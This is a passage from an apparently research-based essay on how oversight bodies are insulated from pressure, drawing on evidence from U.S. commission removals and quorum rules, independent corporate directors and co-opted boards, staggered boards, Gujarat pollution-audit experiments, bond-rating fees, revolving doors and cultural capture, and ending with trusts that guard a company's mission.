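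The three lawsuits also show that it matters who holds the seat while a case is pending. Cook had an order that kept her in office, so the delay did her little harm. Slaughter and Wilcox were out of office, so each month of delay gave the president what he wanted, whatever the final judgment might be. Humphrey's heirs won the legal argument in 1935, but he never got his office back.

### Empty seats and quorum rules

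On the day of the *Slaughter* ruling, the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans, and three empty seats. This complied with the FTC's party-balance rule, which limits each party to three seats and so guarantees a member from outside the majority party only when at least four seats are filled. A president who can dismiss members and leave their seats empty can therefore follow the rule and face no opposition on the commission. Sotomayor warned that a president could reduce a commission to its chair.

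By 2025, party-balance rules had been bringing committed members of the opposing party onto commissions for about two decades, which gave presidents more reason to want to remove them. Removal protection kept those members in place, so the two rules depended on each other more than a list of separate protections would suggest.

The effect of dismissals on an agency's work depends on its quorum, the number of members who must be present before it can act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission lost its quorum when the president fired its two Democrats in January 2025. The Federal Election Commission had only two members left by the end of that year and could not penalize anyone. Many commissions have no quorum requirement in their statutes, and two of the eight boards that Jones and colleagues studied have none. The president's remaining allies at those agencies can continue to act after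 the dismissals.

A quorum rule can prevent a president from taking over an agency, but it also lets the president shut the agency down by dismissing enough members to leave it without a quorum. That benefits a president who wants less enforcement and the businesses that would have been targets. A president who wants the agency to issue new rules has a reason not to dismiss members, because the agency would be unable to issue them.

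The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use such rules more widely now that it can no longer rely on removal protection. It could require a quorum large enough that the Senate can stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm the president's nominees. It could also require a supermajority vote, so that members from the president's party would need at least one other member's vote if they held only a bare majority. The law would have to define the supermajority as a share of all seats, not of the members still in office, or a president could get around it by dismissing the minority. Such a rule can cause deadlocks, as it has at the Federal Election Commission, which already works this way. To pass the law, Congress would also need either the signature of a president whose power it would limit or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

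## Independent directors and staggered boards in companies

Researchers can test insulation rules more thoroughly on companies than on federal commissions. Thousands of listed companies have boards, investors put a price on each company every day, and in 2003 the main American stock exchanges adopted a rule requiring most of them to have a majority of independent directors.

Nearly all of this research judges directors by how well they serve shareholders, such as by firing a chief executive whose results are poor, holding down executive pay or raising the share price. The results therefore show whether directors resist managers, but not whether they would give up profit to protect a company's public mission, as the guardians of such a mission sometimes must.

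### Whom the exchanges call independent

NYSE (2026), the listing manual of the New York Stock Exchange, defines an independent director in two steps. The board must decide that the director has no material relationship with the company. Certain ties also disqualify a director whatever the board thinks:

- a job at the company within the last three years, or a close relative who was one of its executive officers in that time
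- more than $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of the last three years, not counting directors' fees
- certain current or recent ties to the company's auditor
- an executive post at another company where one of this company's executives helps to set pay
- a job at a business whose trade with the company exceeds $1 million a year or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater

The last limit grows with the size of the other business. A director who works for a supplier with $10 billion in revenue can pass this test even if the company buys $200 million of goods from that supplier every year. The board must still find the relationship immaterial, but the director's own colleagues make that judgment. Nasdaq, the other large American exchange, also requires an independent majority, according to a guide to both exchanges' rules by the law firm Sidley (2024).

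These tests cover jobs, money and family, but not friendship or who recruited the director. A company's gift to a charity that a director runs doesn't automatically disqualify the director, whatever its size. The company must disclose large gifts, and the board should consider whether they matter.

*The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) describes a 2003 case in which a Delaware judge did not accept that two Stanford professors were independent. The software company Oracle had asked them to decide what should happen to a shareholder lawsuit against its directors. The defendants included another Stanford professor who had taught one of the two, a major donor to the university, and Oracle's chief executive, who had given Stanford millions and was considering giving more. The exchange's specific tests would not have ruled out the two professors.

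The manual also says that owning even a large amount of stock does not by itself prevent a director from being independent, because "the concern is independence from management". A director who would lose a lot of money if the company gave up a profitable product can therefore count as independent.

### Correlations with performance

Before 2003, companies largely chose how many independent directors to have. In *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, Bhagat and Black (1998) found that, in a large sample of American companies, those with more independent boards did no better in the long run. Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud helped bring about the new rules, had 11 independent directors out of 14.

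A comparison like this can miss a real benefit of independent directors. Companies in trouble tend to add them, as Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model predicts, so effective directors may look ineffective because they join companies that are already performing badly.

The correlation also changes over time. Using data from 1998 to 2007, Bhagat and Bolton (2013) found in *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance* that companies with more independent boards had worse operating performance before 2002 but better performance afterwards. The reforms may have made independent directors more effective. But they also changed which companies had independent directors, since many that would have chosen other directors no longer could. We can't tell from the correlation alone which explanation is right.

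### Companies that had to change their boards

The 2003 rules made a better test possible because they forced only some companies to change. *Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2013) followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009. About a quarter of them lacked an independent majority in 2001, before the exchanges proposed the rules. The study matched these companies with similar ones that already complied and compared how the two groups treated failing chief executives before and after the change.

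They used news reports to decide which departures were forced, and counted 442 out of 1,902. They then estimated how much the risk of dismissal rises when a company's performance falls from the 75th percentile of the sample to the 25th. They also examined a second rule, which requires the committee that nominates directors to consist only of independent directors.

| Rule the company had not met | Measure of performance | Rise in dismissal risk before the rules | Further rise afterwards, relative to compliant companies |
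|---|---|---|---|
| Independent majority | Share returns | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Independent majority | Operating profit | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Independent nominating committee | Share returns | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Independent nominating committee | Operating profit | 0.65 points | 2.1 points |

Compared with boards at companies that already complied, boards that had to change became more than twice as responsive to poor results when deciding whether to fire the chief executive. The absolute risk of being fired remained small. Responsiveness increased most at the companies that started furthest from an independent majority, as one would expect if the new directors caused the change.

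The finding on nominating committees is more directly relevant to insulation rules. It held even at companies with an independent majority, and it was stronger where the chief executive had sat on the committee. Directors seem to become tougher when the person they oversee no longer helps decide who joins or stays on the board. By contrast, independent audit and compensation committees had no significant effect on dismissals.

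Some companies met the new rules without changing their directors. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) points out that the exchanges' definition allowed some directors to be reclassified from "non-independent" to "independent". If Guo and Masulis's sample includes such companies, the true effect of new directors is probably larger than estimated, since reclassifying existing directors gives a board little new reason to fire anyone.

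Chief executives may have found other ways to protect themselves. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that after the rules took effect, chief executives at the affected companies became more closely connected to their own top executives, through appointments and older social ties. This did not happen at companies that had added independent directors with social ties to the chief executive. Kim and Lu conclude that connections to executives and connections to directors are substitutes, much like the "seesaw effect" at central banks.

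Guo and Masulis cite work by Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan, who found that the independent-majority rule had no effect on chief executives' total pay and that companies forced to adopt an independent compensation committee paid them more. The committees may have negotiated poorly, or chief executives may have demanded more money to take the job because tougher monitoring made them easier to fire.

### The cost of information

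Boards do more than fire failing chief executives, and independent directors may be worse than insiders at other parts of the job. An outsider who attends a few meetings a year has to rely on managers' reports to learn what an insider who runs a division already knows about it.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used the new rules to test whether this matters. They used stock analysts' earnings forecasts to estimate how hard each company is for outsiders to understand. A company counts as hard to understand if few analysts follow it, or if their forecasts differ widely or turn out to be wrong. They then compared performance in 2000 and 2005 at companies that had to add independent directors under the rules and companies that did not.

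On average, adding independent directors made no clear difference. But Tung reports large differences between the two ends of the scale. These are the estimated effects of a 10% increase in the percentage of independent directors:

| Measure | Quarter of companies with the cheapest information | Quarter with the costliest information |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | +1.3% | −1.7% |
| Market value relative to the cost of replacing the company's assets | +8.1% | −15.8% |
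| Annual share return | +3.8% | −2.4% |

The gains and losses roughly cancel out when averaged, which may help explain why earlier researchers found no link. The result also seems to reflect directors' oversight more than their advice. Expertise should matter most when a board gives advice, but directors' financial expertise, academic posts and business experience had no significant effect on performance.

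Analysts' forecasts are an imperfect guide to what directors know, because directors can ask for documents that analysts never see. Companies also influence these forecasts through the guidance they give. A chief executive who wants weak oversight could therefore make the company harder to understand, in which case poor governance would partly cause the difficulty of getting information as well as result from it.

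Even so, the finding shows a weakness in most insulation rules. A long term and protection from dismissal make it safe for board members to object, but don't help them notice problems. If only the company's staff understand its product, a secure board may still have to rely on what they tell it.

Independent directors can also leave more easily than executives when a company is in trouble. Stulz (2010), in *The Dark Side of Outside Directors*, describes research with Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and Angie Low on whether outside directors quit when companies need them most. The three judged this drawback of board independence to be economically significant. A director whose main career is elsewhere has a reputation to protect and loses little by resigning, while an executive on the same board would lose a job.

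### Share prices after a director's death

Companies choose when to appoint and replace directors, so Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, instead used sudden deaths between 1994 and 2007 to estimate how much investors valued independent directors. When an independent director died suddenly, the company's share price fell by 0.85% on average, a loss of about $35 million in market value for a typical company in the sample.

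The price change was 1.8 percentage points higher when the current chief executive had appointed the director who died, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011). If, for example, half of the directors who died were such appointees, an average fall of 0.85% would consist of a fall of about 1.75% for the others and almost no change for the appointees. Investors seem to have placed little value on independent directors whom the chief executive had appointed.

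The price change was also 0.16 percentage points higher for each year the director had served. Nguyen and Nielsen treat long service as a sign of weaker independence, because directors grow closer to the managers they oversee. Indices of regulators' formal independence, by contrast, give agencies higher scores for long terms. Both views can be right, since a long term protects a member from the appointer but gives the overseen business more time to win the member over. A simpler possible explanation for the link with tenure is that investors expected long-serving directors to retire soon anyway.

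These estimates come from 108 directors' deaths and measure what investors believed in the days around each one. Investors had money at stake, but they could not see what the directors had done in board meetings.

### Directors who joined under the current chief executive

The deaths suggest that the exchanges' definition misses something important about how directors get their seats. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) calculated the share of each board that had joined after the current chief executive took office, at large, mid-sized and some smaller American companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 47% of directors were co-opted in this sense. Independent directors who were already there when the chief executive took office made up only 35% of the average board.

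An increase of one standard deviation in the share of co-opted directors, meaning those who joined the board after the chief executive took office, cut the link between poor performance and the chief executive's dismissal by about two-thirds. Pay and capital spending were also higher where more of the board was co-opted. Co-opted independent directors behaved much like other co-opted directors, while independent directors who predated the chief executive were associated with tighter oversight. The overall percentage of independent directors explained very little.

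Co-option rises the longer a chief executive stays, so Coles and colleagues repeated the analysis after removing the part of co-option that tenure explains, and found similar results. The chief executive's past success is harder to control for, because in Hermalin and Weisbach's model it makes the board friendlier and also gives directors a good reason to keep the chief executive.

Some of these results can also be read more favorably. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, notes that a weaker link between pay and performance could be a deliberate way to encourage innovation, since a chief executive whose pay drops whenever a project fails will avoid risky ones.

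Like Guo and Masulis, Coles and colleagues used the exchange rules as a natural experiment. They reasoned that companies without an independent majority had to appoint new directors under the existing chief executive, which made their boards more co-opted, and they found that oversight generally weakened as a result. This is hard to reconcile with Guo and Masulis's finding that such companies became quicker to fire a failing chief executive.

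The results may differ partly because Coles and colleagues hold the percentage of independent directors constant to estimate the effect of co-option alone, while Guo and Masulis estimate the net effect of everything the rules changed. A newly recruited independent director could be a better monitor than the insider they replace but a worse one than a director who helped to hire the chief executive. The two teams also define dismissal differently. Coles and colleagues count every departure before the age of 60 as forced, so they would count someone who leaves at 58 for a better job as fired, but not someone who is fired at 62. Guo and Masulis use news reports to identify dismissals, which is more reliable, and their study is the better guide to the rules' overall effect.

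### Shared backgrounds and sympathetic analysts

Some directors have a connection with the chief executive that began long before either joined the company. In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) checked whether directors and chief executives at the 100 largest American companies between 1996 and 2005 shared a university, military service, a home region, an academic discipline or an industry. They called a director socially dependent if at least two of the five applied. By the ordinary definition, 87% of boards had an independent majority, but only 62% did once Hwang and Kim stopped counting socially dependent directors as independent.

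Tung reports that a conventionally independent board made no significant difference to the chief executive's pay. Chief executives whose boards were also socially independent were paid $3.3 million less, compared with average pay of $12.8 million. Socially dependent boards were less likely to replace the chief executive, and they cut pay less after a fall in the share price.

A company with a difficult business might want directors who get on well with its chief executive, and might also need to pay the chief executive more. Hwang and Kim tested this possibility by checking whether the extra pay they attributed to social ties was followed by better results, and found that it was followed by worse ones. However, they did not account for how many directors had joined under the current chief executive, so some of the apparent effect of a shared background may be due to co-option.

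A company can also seek directors who have already shown that they like it. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2012), in *Hiring Cheerleaders*, studied stock analysts who later joined the boards of companies they had covered. These analysts had recommended buying the companies' shares 82.0% of the time, compared with 56.9% for all other analysts. They were also worse at their jobs than other analysts, so the companies were probably not just choosing the best experts. After the appointments, the companies manipulated their reported earnings more and performed poorly.

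These analysts had no job at the company and no business ties to it, so they met the formal definition of independence. Nobody had to pressure them after they joined the board, because the analysts selected already thought well of management.

A company's gifts to charity can create a tie to a director who has already joined the board. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* compares companies that do and do not give to charities connected with the directors who set executive pay, and links such gifts to higher excess pay for the chief executive.

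A regulator could add friendship, education and charity to the list of disqualifying ties. Tung doubts that this would work, because counting a shared home region or industry would disqualify huge numbers of people, and the list would still miss other connections. He suggests relying more on judges. A judge can examine a particular director's ties to a particular defendant, as the Delaware judge did in the Oracle case, but only after someone sues.

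### Companies with a controlling shareholder

In some companies, a shareholder has the most power over directors. If one person or group holds more than half of the votes, the NYSE doesn't require the company to have a majority of independent directors or independent nominating and compensation committees. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only slightly more than 9% of the shares to hold a majority of the votes.

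In 2017 the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani argued that independent directors are poorly placed to protect other investors in companies with a controlling shareholder. That shareholder decides who joins the board and who stays, so a director who wants another term has a reason to avoid conflict, like a regulator who needs a minister's consent for reappointment. Bebchuk and Hamdani proposed giving outside investors a say in choosing or keeping some independent directors. Their argument is based on incentives rather than measurement, but it fits the evidence on nominating committees, where changing who selects directors affected how boards behaved.

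### Staggered boards and takeovers

Directors can also use insulation rules to protect themselves and managers from shareholders. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (Miah, Hasan and Mollah, 2025) found that American companies with more co-opted directors had more defenses against hostile takeovers between 2012 and 2022. The size of the link is unclear, because the paper reports that companies with co-opted boards had only 0.8% more defenses than others, but also that each 1% increase in the share of co-opted directors went with a 1.4% increase in its index of defenses. The cause may also run the other way, because a chief executive who is safe from takeovers will stay longer, and more directors will join during that time.

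A staggered board is one of the best-known takeover defenses. The company usually divides its directors into three groups, and shareholders elect one group each year for a three-year term. If a board is staggered, Delaware law normally lets shareholders remove directors only for cause. A bidder must therefore win two annual elections to replace a majority of the board, which takes between one and two years. During that time, the sitting directors can keep a "poison pill" in place, a plan that makes a takeover prohibitively expensive by letting shareholders other than the bidder buy new stock at a discount.

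Critics say that staggered boards protect bad managers. In 2005 Bebchuk and the economist Alma Cohen reported that companies with staggered boards had lower market values than comparable companies without them. But the low values may have come first, because a company with a low value is an attractive takeover target and so has more reason to adopt or keep a staggered board.

In a 2017 study, Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe tried to avoid this problem by following the same companies over time, using data that began in 1978. They found no evidence that adopting a staggered board lowered a company's value. Adoption was associated with higher value at companies where innovation or close relationships with employees, customers and suppliers mattered more. They suggest that a staggered board makes such a company's promises credible, much as an independent regulator does for a government.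 For example, a supplier may build a factory to serve one customer only if it expects that customer's plans to survive a takeover bid. However, companies still choose when to change their boards, and they may do so when they expect their value to change.

Two court rulings in 2010 let researchers study changes in the strength of staggered boards that companies had not chosen themselves. Air Products, an industrial gas company, was trying to buy its rival Airgas, which had a staggered board. In September, Airgas shareholders elected three directors nominated by Air Products. They also voted to hold the next annual meeting in January, four months later, which would have let Air Products win a majority of the board quickly. A Delaware judge allowed the change in October, which weakened staggered boards at many companies. In November, the state's supreme court restored their strength by reversing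 the decision, because the early meeting would have cut short the sitting directors' terms.

If investors thought staggered boards reduced the value of their shares, the shares of affected companies should have risen after the October ruling and fallen after the November one, relative to other companies' shares. Alma Cohen and Charles Wang reported this pattern in 2013. Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov replied that the result was no longer statistically significant when they left out a few very small or very cheap stocks. Cohen and Wang answered that the result held in a wide range of other tests.

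The dispute remains open, but a result that depends on a few tiny companies is weak evidence about large ones. The effect of a staggered board probably varies with the business, so an average across all companies would be of little use for judging the effect at any one of them.

At Airgas, three directors also acted against the wishes of the company that had nominated them, Air Products. After joining the board, they examined Air Products' offer and agreed with their new colleagues that the price was too low. Air Products dropped its bid in February 2011, after a judge allowed the board to keep its poison pill.

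### Independence from managers and independence from profit

The three Airgas directors defied their sponsor to get shareholders a better price, as their legal duty required. Their conduct does not show what they would have done if the public interest had conflicted with the share price.

Researchers' measures can even favor boards that act against a company's mission. Suppose a chief executive withdraws a profitable but dangerous product and the share price falls. In Guo and Masulis's analysis, a board that responded by firing the chief executive would count as vigilant, and one that stood by the decision would count as lax. Duchin and colleagues' performance measures would include the lost profit but not the harm avoided.

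The two aims also call for different rules on share ownership. Bhagat and Bolton recommend measuring the quality of a company's governance by the dollar value of its directors' shares, because directors who own more should take better care of shareholders' investment. But a founder who wants trustees to put a mission ahead of profit has reason to bar them from owning shares.

The findings about selection and information are more likely to apply to such trustees, because those findings don't depend on what the overseer is trying to protect. A chief executive who helps choose a safety board can pick people who already admire the company, just as companies picked friendly analysts. Trustees who cannot tell whether a product is dangerous will struggle to stop its release, even if they own no shares and nobody can dismiss them.

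## Experiments on who pays and who hires the overseer

Many businesses pay the people who check them. Companies hire the accountants who audit their books, and borrowers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. This gives the overseer an obvious reason to keep the customer happy. It is harder to show that the money changes what the overseer reports, because researchers rarely have their own record of the truth. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a team of economists could check auditors' reports on factory pollution against independent measurements.

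### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring yearly audits of factories that were likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Several rules are meant to keep the auditors independent. Audit teams must have technical qualifications and renew their certificates every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their certificates.

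The rules did not make the audits reliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all admitted this before the experiment began. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

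The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw placed 233 of them under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
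- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Checking a fifth of the readings is a stronger deterrent than it may sound. If an auditor invented one reading at each of ten plants, and each reading had an independent 20% chance of being remeasured, the chance that at least one would be remeasured is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

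Late in the second year, the engineers also took measurements at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups. The figures below are calculated from their estimates for all pollutants combined.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
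| According to the repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Gap due to false reporting | 29 points | 5 points |

The pattern was clearest for particles from boiler chimneys. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but 59% of the repeat measurements were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Such readings are easy to invent and unlikely to attract attention. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' readings fell in this range, still above the engineers' 14%, so some false reporting continued.

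In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported differently when someone else hired, paid and checked them. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under the old and new systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. The new system therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors, whereas much of the evidence on company boards concerns choosing people who already sympathize with management.

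Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the average effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

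Pollution could fall without more plants meeting the limit because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. These plants faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported accurately. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants less than 50% over it. Honest auditors therefore reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on their findings. An oversight board that reports problems accurately will likewise achieve little if nobody with power acts on its reports.

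### Why the experiment cannot isolate one change

Every plant under the new system received the whole package, so the experiment can't show which part made auditors more honest. Testing the parts separately would have required more groups, and 473 plants were too few to divide further.

They also doubted that the parts would work well separately. If auditors earned more but nobody checked them, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. If engineers checked the readings but factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

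The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonus started, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the researchers did not assign the timing at random, so anything else that changed for those plants at the start of the second year could have caused the jump.

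This uncertainty matters to anyone copying the reform for an oversight board. A charter can easily provide for a fixed fee and an outside appointer, but rewarding accuracy is much harder when a board judges whether a product is safe enough to sell, because nobody can measure the right answer two weeks later. If the repeat measurements caused most of the improvement in Gujarat, a board with only the other changes might improve much less. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect could weaken over time, for instance if the engineers who check the auditors begin to collude with them.

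### When borrowers began to pay for ratings

Bond ratings provide evidence on the effect of who pays, separate from who hires, though without random assignment. A rating agency assesses how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain this, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

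S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The increase lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which would save the issuer of a $50 million bond about $50,000 a year. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees, where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

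However, higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. The proposed explanation is that a contract with an agency encourages a company to share nonpublic information with it. If so, S&P's ratings may have risen partly because it learned good news that investors had not heard.

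Both explanations may be partly right. The increase for bonds of lower credit quality fits either one, because private information could matter most for weak borrowers. The link with fees suggests bias more strongly, unless companies that pay more also share more information. Investors also doubt ratings paid for by issuers. Badoer, Demiroglu and James (2019) found in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that investors demand higher interest when an agency paid by the issuer gives a better rating than one paid by investors.

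The dispute suggests that a board that refuses a company's money might also lose access to information. That loss could matter, because independent directors already tend to do worse at companies that outsiders find hard to understand. Such a board may therefore need a separate right to see the company's documents and question its staff.

### Jobs with the regulated business

A business can also reward an overseer with a job later. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studies this at the U.S. patent office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many examiners leave after a few years for better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications for inventors. Examiners can see which firm filed each application, and supervisors seldom look closely at their decisions.

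The study linked more than a million applications to the examiners who handled them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners who left for law firms granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers. This estimate compares how the same examiner treated different firms, so it doesn't just reflect some examiners being lenient with everyone. Examiners also probably couldn't pick out easy applications from a favored firm, because the patent office assigns applications almost randomly within each technical group.

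A firm might still have hired examiners because they had granted its patents, or an examiner might have admired a firm's work and later wanted to join it. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for leniency toward firms that might have hired an examiner but did not. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer. Examiners who left also favored firms near the university they had attended, where people often want to live, while those who stayed at the patent office did not. The favoritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring more.

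The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality. This could happen without an explicit deal, since an examiner who hopes for a job may avoid annoying the firms that could offer one.

Lawyers at the SEC show nearly the opposite pattern. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. Those who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. When a lawyer's future firm was at the 75th percentile of specialization in such work rather than the median, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges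 against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely.

However, some outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington or later joined firms with many former SEC staff. A more serious problem is that the data include only cases the SEC filed. A lawyer could help a future employer most effectively by recommending no case, and the researchers could not observe those decisions.

The two jobs also create different incentives. A law firm that files patents benefits directly when an examiner approves its applications. A firm that defends companies against the SEC wants lawyers who understand enforcement, and an SEC lawyer can show skill by bringing a tough case. Such a case doesn't hurt the firm unless its own client is the target, and it may bring the firm more business. This could explain why the prospect of a job made patent examiners lenient and SEC lawyers aggressive, although neither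 study tests the explanation directly.

A ban on later employment might therefore remove a temptation in one agency and a reason to work hard in another. It could also discourage good candidates, as both studies point out. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise concludes that judgments about revolving-door moves vary with the agency.

### Cultural capture

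Overseers can favor an industry even if they get nothing from it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) describes how regulators can come to share an industry's view of the world, which he calls cultural capture. They may sincerely believe they are serving the public. Kwak wanted to explain why American regulators loosened so many rules for banks before the 2008 financial crisis, because bribery and hopes of a lucrative job seemed to be only part of the answer.

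Kwak describes three ways the industry can influence its regulators. Regulators may see people in the industry as members of their own group and trust them more. They may defer to bankers because bankers are rich or seem sophisticated. They may also know bankers socially, perhaps because their children attend the same school, and find it uncomfortable to reject their arguments. Kwak recounts that when staff from the new consumer finance bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010, an executive mistook another visitor for one of them. The visitor, who worked for a bank regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

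Psychologists and economists have good evidence for the underlying tendencies. In one experiment, Swiss army trainees randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than others. In another, people offered more money to players whom the researchers had labeled "stars", supposedly for their performance in a trivia quiz. But these experiments do not show how much such tendencies affect a regulator with legal duties and colleagues who may object.

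Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined a decision, because a regulator who agreed with the banks may have found their economic arguments convincing, as many independent economists did. His *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) gives an example from the SEC's investigation of Goldman Sachs. A veteran lawyer wanted to pursue the bank's senior executives, but the head of the team described the people they dealt with as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak sees this as sympathy for a whole class of defendants. He also admits he cannot judge whether the SEC would have won the broader case, so the example is better evidence of the attitude than of its effect.

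In a rare attempt to test Kwak's account of group identity directly, *I just cannot get you out of my head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014) surveyed supervisors at two Dutch financial regulators. Supervisors who had worked in finance were more likely to identify with the industry, and those who identified with it performed worse at their tasks. This association was weaker among those who identified strongly with their profession as supervisors. The results support Kwak's account, but the survey cannot establish that identification caused the poor performance. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues also checked whether SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms were easier on defendants, and found no systematic difference.

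Cultural capture is therefore a plausible risk, but there is little direct evidence for it. It matters for board design because rules on pay and later employment would do little to prevent it.

### Four questions to ask of any board

This research suggests four questions about commercial pressure that a list of insulation rules can leave unanswered.

The source of a board's money matters less than whether the payer can withhold it. A compulsory levy on all factories could fund honest auditors if no factory could reduce its share by getting a better report. The fees that Barkow criticized at two banking agencies were dangerous because a bank could switch regulators and take its fees with it. For a company's trustees, the question is whether executives can cut the trustees' pay or staff budget after an unwelcome decision.

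The factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors. Using an outsider to appoint a board's members separates the appointer from the business under oversight, but only if the business also has no say in whether members keep their seats. Selection is also the best opportunity to guard against cultural capture, because the appointer can look for people with different backgrounds and loyalties.

**Who supplies the board's information?** The auditors in Gujarat could take their own samples, and the engineers could check their work without warning. Many boards see only what managers choose to show them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes the opposite danger, "information capture", in which companies bury an agency in complex material that it has to consider. A board needs a right to inspect and enough expert staff to use it. The outside assessors that AI developers such as OpenAI bring in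 can help, but the same four questions apply to them.

**Where do its members work next?** Likely future employers may gain from lenient decisions now, as the patent firms did, or they may value a reputation for toughness. Part-time members often have other jobs, so the same question applies to their current employers and clients. A waiting period before members can join the business may help where future employers would gain from leniency, but it will also deter some of the people who understand the business best.

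## Trusts and independent boards that guard a company's mission

The four questions about money, selection, information and later jobs arise when someone buys a company and promises to respect its mission. A seller who doubts the promise can insist on a protected body to enforce it, such as a committee the buyer does not control. Most of these bodies can only object to what the owner does. Foundations that own companies have more power because they elect the directors.

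### Editors who resigned before anyone could protect them

Rupert Murdoch already owned two British national newspapers when he bought *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* in 1981, so he needed the government's consent. The trade secretary, John Biffen, gave it on conditions. The papers' holding company would have independent national directors, and Murdoch needed their approval to appoint or dismiss either editor. Existing independent directors had to approve new ones, and breaking the conditions was a criminal offence.

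Harold Evans became editor of *The Times* under these rules and lasted about a year. Murdoch asked him to resign in March 1982, and Evans held out for about a week before agreeing. The independent directors could have blocked a dismissal, but they had no vote on a resignation. Evans later accused Murdoch of interfering with the paper's politics, while his critics, including some senior colleagues, blamed his management. Even if the directors had supported him, he would still have had to work for an owner who wanted him gone.

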